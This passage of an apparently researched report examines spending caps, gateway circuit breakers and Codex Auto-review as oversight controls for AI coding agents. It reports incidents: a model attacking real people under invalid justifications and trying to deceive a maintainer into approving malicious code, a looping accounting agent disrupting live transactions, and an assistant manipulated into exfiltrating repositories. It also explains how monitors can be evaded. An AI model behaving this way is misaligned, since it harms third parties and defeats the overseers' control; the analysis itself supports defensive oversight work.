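These API limits don't protect every customer. Anthropic charges for its hosted Code Review on the Anthropic bill, even if the organisation gets the rest of Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, so an AWS or Google spending cap wouldn't count those charges. Before relying on a cap, a team can run one review and check which account is billed.

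Willison reports that Google Cloud launched its spending caps only in July 2026 and that AWS announced its project limits in September, at first for a limited number of customers. Unless an owner steps in, an AWS project that reaches its limit stays paused for the rest of the month, which is far too long when a false alarm has stopped a review bot.

### Error messages that restart the spending

A provider's refusal works as a stop only if the bot handles the error correctly. Anthropic's API returns error 400, labeled as an invalid request, when a customer reaches a spending limit they have set. That code usually means the program sent a malformed request, so a coding agent reading the logs might try to repair a valid one. The message includes the time when access resumes, which is a more reliable sign of a spending limit than the error code.

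When a spending limit is reached, Anthropic's company gateway returns error 429, the standard code for "too many requests". Cloudflare's review bot responds to that kind of error by switching to another model. A bot built the same way could respond to a spending limit by switching to a second provider and spending more money there. According to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, the response also includes a billing label and an instruction not to retry. A bot with a backup model should check for these before it switches.

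The response also includes the number of seconds until the limit resets. A program that follows this instruction by waiting that long and trying again will restart a loop at midnight. If the team wants a person to resume the bot, its code has to stop after a billing refusal and not retry automatically.

### Turning the gateway into a circuit breaker

Anthropic calls its gateway's spending limits a circuit breaker, but with the default settings they don't fully meet the definition. A daily cap resets at midnight UTC. The gateway also lets requests through if it can't reach its spending database within two seconds, so that a database fault doesn't stop everyone's work. A team can set the gateway to refuse requests instead.

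An organisation-wide cap can be misleading because the gateway applies it to each developer separately. A cap of $500 a month would let 50 developers spend up to $25,000 in total, so it doesn't replace a shared team budget.

The gateway does get several difficult details right. It charges unknown models at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so a new model never counts as free. If a program cancels a response before the usage record arrives, the gateway estimates the cost of the text already sent, which roughly corrects the undercounting of cancelled reviews.

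A team can add a human resume with a cap of zero, which blocks every request. The steps are simple:

1. The review bot signs in to the gateway under its own identity, with a normal daily cap.
2. The team's own program checks the bot's spending, which the gateway's management interface reports.
3. When spending passes the threshold, the program replaces the bot's cap with zero.
4. Midnight resets the spending counter, but the cap is still zero, so the bot stays paused.
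5. An authorised person looks into the cause and sets a new cap.

The gateway logs who changed each cap, along with the old and new values. The program that sets the cap to zero needs a key that could also raise it, so neither the bot nor the coding agent should be able to read that key.

This works for bots and coding agents that send their requests through the gateway. It doesn't cover Anthropic's hosted Code Review, which runs on Anthropic's own systems.

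### Which services meet the full definition

None of the hosted review services clearly pauses at a spending limit and stays paused until a person resumes it. Claude Ship might, depending on how its spending limits work, but a buyer should assume it doesn't until a test shows that it does.

Claude Code Review and Copilot, when its budget is set to stop usage, both stop automatically at a spending limit, but they restart on a set date even if no one has resumed them. CodeRabbit pauses automatically and restarts when someone comments, but it has no dollar limit. For a team mainly worried about a loop on one pull request, CodeRabbit's pause is probably the better protection because it takes effect after five reviews, not after the month's budget is spent.

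An interactive Copilot session has a spending limit that pauses work until a person resumes it, but the limit applies to the coding agent, not a review bot. Bugbot's limit covers only automatic fixes, and Kodus and Harness leave stopping the bot entirely to the customer. FivexL's own build meets the definition, so adding such a limit isn't technically hard for a team that controls the bot's access to its models.

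### What a buyer has to add

The missing parts depend on the service.

| Service | What to add |
|---|---|
| Claude Ship and Claude Code Review | A daily dollar limit, and a restart that doesn't depend on the billing period |
| CodeRabbit | A dollar limit across all pull requests, a check for a real review, and control over who can resume |
| GitHub Copilot code review | A budget that stops usage, a daily limit below it, and a human resume |
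| Cursor Bugbot | A dollar limit on reviews, and a limit on fixes from other agents |
| Kodus and Harness | An automatic stop and a human resume |

A customer can control the pushes that trigger a hosted bot, even though they can't change the bot's code. A small program could count reviews as they start, multiply the count by the repository's average cost per review, and revoke the coding agent's push access when the total passes the daily limit. At Anthropic's prices, a $200 limit covers 8 to 13 reviews, so even a rough estimate would stop the loop of pushes and reviews early. Push access would stay off until an authorised person restored it.

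This works with any review service that runs on pushes, provided the agent has its own account. It doesn't stop reviews triggered in other ways, such as by a comment, so the vendor's monthly cap is still needed.

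## What a spending pause adds to oversight of coding agents

A team may add a spending pause only to control its bill, but the pause also makes somebody look at an agent that has been working alone. This form of oversight takes fairly little effort. However, it can miss a serious mistake, because an agent can make one without doing enough work to reach the spending limit.

### Why spending is a useful signal

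The provider counts the tokens, so an agent without access to the meter can't alter the count. This matters because coding agents tend to try to get past whatever stops them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI optimises its coding agent, Codex, to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle.

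A spending total also doesn't depend on the agent's explanations, which can be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside a security test. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Someone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning could easily believe such a justification, whereas a spending breaker works the same way whatever the agent intended.

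Spending can also reveal problems that nobody planned for. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) covers LLMjacking, in which attackers use a victim's AI services at the victim's expense. According to Google, these attacks have caused more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges. If the breaker measured the hijacked account, a $200 limit would trip in about three minutes at that rate, even if the team had set it only to stop review loops.

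Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, describes attackers who pool accounts and share costs to get around billing limits on commercial AI services. Spending is therefore a better sign of accidents than of determined attackers.

### The accounting agent that cost $50,000

The Mandiant report also includes an accident, with no attacker involved, in which the bill and the damage grew together. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the case of a global financial services company that had an AI agent reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct read and write access to internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed, and it repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid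 services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

That is at least 250 calls and $833 a minute, or about 120 times aisaac's rate. The table shows what a $200 threshold would have done, assuming the agent spent the money evenly over exactly an hour.

| Delay in the spending figure | Calls before the stop | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | $200 |
| 5 minutes | 1,310 | $4,367 |
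| 10 minutes | 2,560 | $8,533 |
| 8 hours | 15,000 | $50,000 |

A five-minute delay would have added only $35 in aisaac's loop, but here it adds more than $4,000. A breaker for an agent this fast therefore has to check the total before each call.

Churchill slightly overstates the case in arguing that a spending alert would have been useless because the run would have ended before it arrived. If an alert had arrived after five minutes and someone had stopped the agent 15 minutes later, the company would have saved about two thirds of the money. But that requires a person at a desk, and most of the appeal of such an agent is that it can run unattended.

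The breaker would have done less to protect the ledger. Fewer calls would probably have meant fewer disrupted transactions, but the agent had write access to live databases, so one bad call among the first 60 could still have done harm. Churchill recommends letting such an agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. That would have protected the transactions even without a spending limit, although the agent could still have wasted the $50,000.

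The average of $3.33 per call is also oddly high. At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, that would buy more than 800,000 tokens of new input. Either the agent sent enormous prompts, or the charges included other cloud services. If they included other services, a breaker that measured only model tokens would have counted only part of the bill.

### How long agents work without a person

AISI (2026) points out in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision. By default, OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and asks the user before doing anything outside it. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a second AI agent instead.

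Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval.
- Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied 7.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

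Codex therefore stopped for a person about once every 3,300 actions instead of once every 14. If an action takes ten seconds, that means a stop after more than nine hours instead of about two minutes. OpenAI says stops fell overall by a factor of roughly 200. By the end of April, this mode accounted for most of OpenAI employees' token use in the Codex desktop app.

These figures count how often the agent stops to ask, not how long sessions last or how often people interrupt an agent on their own initiative, which would better show how closely anyone is watching. Evidence on session length is more anecdotal. Churchill's company, Workloft, runs its own agents unattended for days at a time, with a cost budget for every task. Osmani's /ship command can keep working on a pull request for a week.

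When an agent rarely stops to ask, a spending pause may be the first thing that brings a person back. The wait is easy to calculate:

hours until the pause = threshold ÷ spending per hour

With a $200 threshold and nothing spent beforehand, aisaac's loop would pause after about 29 minutes. At Cloudflare's prices, a loop on a stack of eight pull requests would pause after two and a half hours, and a loop on a single pull request after 20 hours. A loop using a cheaper model would run even longer before pausing, and a limit on the agent's own spending would never pause an agent that runs on a flat subscription.

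A team that wants the pause for oversight as well as to protect its budget should also limit how long an agent may work alone. If the limit is four hours, the agent should stop then even if it has spent only $3.

### Harm that costs almost nothing

An agent can do a great deal of damage while spending very little. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security assessment in which Mandiant's testers manipulated a company's internal AI assistant into copying sensitive code repositories to an outside GitHub account. If this took 20 calls, as the review did in the earlier example, it would have cost around 55 cents, far too little to trigger a $200 limit.

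Mandiant also investigated a real intrusion at a software company, where an AI coding assistant recommended a package that an attacker had poisoned. The attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 internal repositories and stole source code and credentials. The assistant contributed only that one recommendation, which would have cost about as much as recommending a safe package.

AISI's incident is closer to the work of coding agents because it involved a pull request. The *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 test that ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI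 found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had created unusual conditions by giving the agents open internet access and switching off some of the models' safety filters, and it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The case is still a good test of what spending measures, because malicious code costs no more to write than harmless code of the same length, and a review bot would charge about the same to read either.

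A strict budget for each run might have ended the attempt, because the activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, but only by luck. Security challenges are supposed to take models a long time, so a budget low enough to stop this run early would probably have stopped many legitimate ones too.

AISI discovered the activity when its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and shut down all the runs within an hour. It has since started adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance kept the activity from succeeding, and only narrowly. At the open-source project, a person caught it by reading a pull request, the step an overloaded team is most tempted to leave to a bot.

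### When the pause removes a reviewer

A review bot is itself a form of oversight. A spending limit that pauses only the bot seems a strange safety measure, because the coding agent can keep pushing code with less scrutiny than before.

Pausing a review bot can greatly reduce oversight in projects where people do little of the reviewing, because the bot may be the only reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found many AI-generated pull requests get no review. When they are reviewed, automated agents do a substantial part of the work, and people often steer the coding agent instead of independently checking its code.

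However, the reviews that a breaker stops are rarely the most valuable. In Victoria's example, each review found about a third fewer issues than the one before. If that continued, the tenth review would find about 0.3 issues. At aisaac's average price, finding an issue would then cost $83, compared with about $2 in the first review.

Even that may overstate the value of the tenth review in an unattended loop, because no person reads it. Only the coding agent acts on it, and the agent's fixes can add new bugs. More reviews didn't make the code safer in Contrast Security's failed run, and a person could have settled the original disagreement in a minute or two.

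Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about reviewing AI-written pull requests. Respondents were more willing to spend time on a request with a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, testing beyond the automated checks, a contributor who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code after it merges. These are stated preferences, so people may behave differently with a real queue. A tenth automated review does very little to meet these preferences, but a pause at least gives someone a reason to take responsibility for the work.

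A breaker that pauses a whole repository stops the tenth review of one stuck pull request, which hardly matters, but it also stops the first review of everyone else's work, which matters much more. The example team opens 20 pull requests a day. If the bot made substantive comments on 54% of them, as it does at Anthropic, a full-day pause would delay or lose useful comments on about 11.

The team could avoid most of this by reserving money for first reviews. Once spending reached the main limit, the bot would stop repeat reviews but still review each new pull request once. At Cloudflare's average price, reviewing each of the 20 pull requests once would cost about $24 a day. The reserve needs its own cap, because an agent that opened a new pull request for every fix could continue the loop with first reviews.

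If the team stops the coding agent when the review bot pauses, the amount of unreviewed code stops growing. The worst arrangement is to pause the bot, leave the agent running and let its code merge without approval. The spending limit then saves money by removing a safeguard, and the team would be better off paying for the reviews.

The same problem can affect an AI agent that approves actions. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer on OpenAI's forum reports that Auto-review accounted for far more of the 12,092 turns on a dashboard than the models the team had chosen. This is one customer's report, and turns don't measure cost. But if an agent and its overseer share a budget, the overseer can use up much of it. A team should track their usage separately and make sure the agent stops when its overseer can't run.

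### Stopping an agent because of what it does

Codex has a circuit breaker that responds to behaviour instead of money. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how it works in the current open-source version:

1. Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox.
2. The reviewing agent reads the request and a short record of the session, then approves or denies the action.
3. After a denial, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. It has to find a substantially safer method or ask the user.
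4. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews in the same turn, the breaker aborts the turn.

A rule that stops an agent after three denials in a row can act within seconds, before the agent has spent a dollar. It also causes very few false alarms. Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic. If each request independently had a 0.9% chance of denial, the chance of any given three in a row all being denied would be about 1 in 1.4 million. Real denials probably come in clusters, but three in a row is still much stronger evidence of trouble than a $200 bill.

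An ordinary review-fix loop would probably never trigger it. The agent is making normal code changes and pushes, so the reviewer has little reason to deny anything. The counts also apply only to a single turn, so if each new comment from a review bot starts another turn, they reset to zero.

An agent could also be denied fairly often without tripping the breaker. If the reviewer denied every sixth request, there would never be three denials in a row or more than nine in any 50. Some actions also never reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. A breaker that counts denials wouldn't count those commands, but a spending meter would still record the cost of the model calls around them.

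OpenAI warns that Auto-review isn't a security guarantee, and Trębacz and colleagues add that it isn't meant to protect against scheming. A model that hides its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox. In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task.

Auto-review's process for retrying a denied action is also a good model for resuming after a spending pause. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, and the approval doesn't extend to similar actions. Auto-review checks the retry too and can refuse it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. A fixed spending allowance for one named pull request is a similarly narrow approval.

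### The spending pause beside other controls

The table compares what each control could do in four of the cases.

| Control | aisaac's loop | The accounting agent | The copied repositories | The malicious pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending breaker | Stops it | Limits the bill and shortens the disruption | Misses it | Misses it |
| Permission limits | Little help, since the agents needed to push | Protect the databases but not the bill | Can prevent it | Can prevent it |
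| Sandbox and network rules | Little help | Little help, since the agent had legitimate access | Miss it if they allow GitHub | Can prevent it by blocking outside projects |
| Human approval of merges | Too late, since the reviews come first | No effect | No effect | Stopped it |
| Activity logs with alarms | Show a burst of pushes | Show a burst of calls | Show the copying, if an alarm looks for it | Can reveal it; network monitoring did |
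| Stop after repeated denials | Probably misses it | Works only if something denies the calls | Works only if something denies the copying | Works only if something denies the submission |

Only the spending breaker would clearly have stopped aisaac's loop, but it is one of the weakest controls in the last two columns. It complements the other controls but can't replace any of them.

Reasonable network rules can still leave a gap. OpenAI runs Codex internally with a list of expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In Mandiant's assessment, GitHub was an approved destination, so a rule that checked only the domain let the stolen code through. Limiting which GitHub accounts the assistant could push to would have closed that gap.

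Activity logs overlap most with spending limits. InfoQ (2026) recommends giving each agent workload with cloud access its own account and setting alarms on particular actions, such as starting a server or calling a model. It argues that these alarms work when the agent acts, while budget controls work only at invoice time. This is true of budgets that rely on billing data, but a gateway that counts tokens after every call is about as quick as a log. The more important difference is that an alarm can detect a single dangerous action, however little it costs.

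*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that help run networks and cloud services, treats budgets as one of several requirements. It proposes specifying, for each level of autonomy, which tools the agent may use, what evidence it must provide, which independent checks it must pass, how much it may spend on execution, how to roll back its changes, and what records to keep. An agent that only reads logs needs much less of this than one that changes a live system.

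Researchers found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read information and diagnose faults. The evidence was much less complete for agents that change configurations or act in a closed loop, with no person between the diagnosis and the change. A coding agent that responds to a review bot and pushes its own fixes works in such a loop.

Khan's experiments showed that reserving money can keep an agent within its budget, and Trębacz and colleagues measured how often an AI reviewer denies dangerous actions. Both tested related controls, but neither tested whether pausing an agent at a spending limit reduces harm.

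Researchers could test this directly by giving coding agents a mix of normal tasks, loops and harmful changes that cost little, then running the same tasks with and without a spending pause. They would need to record how much damage happened before the pause and whether the person who came back noticed it. Whether the person would notice is harder to predict, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command that was shown to them.
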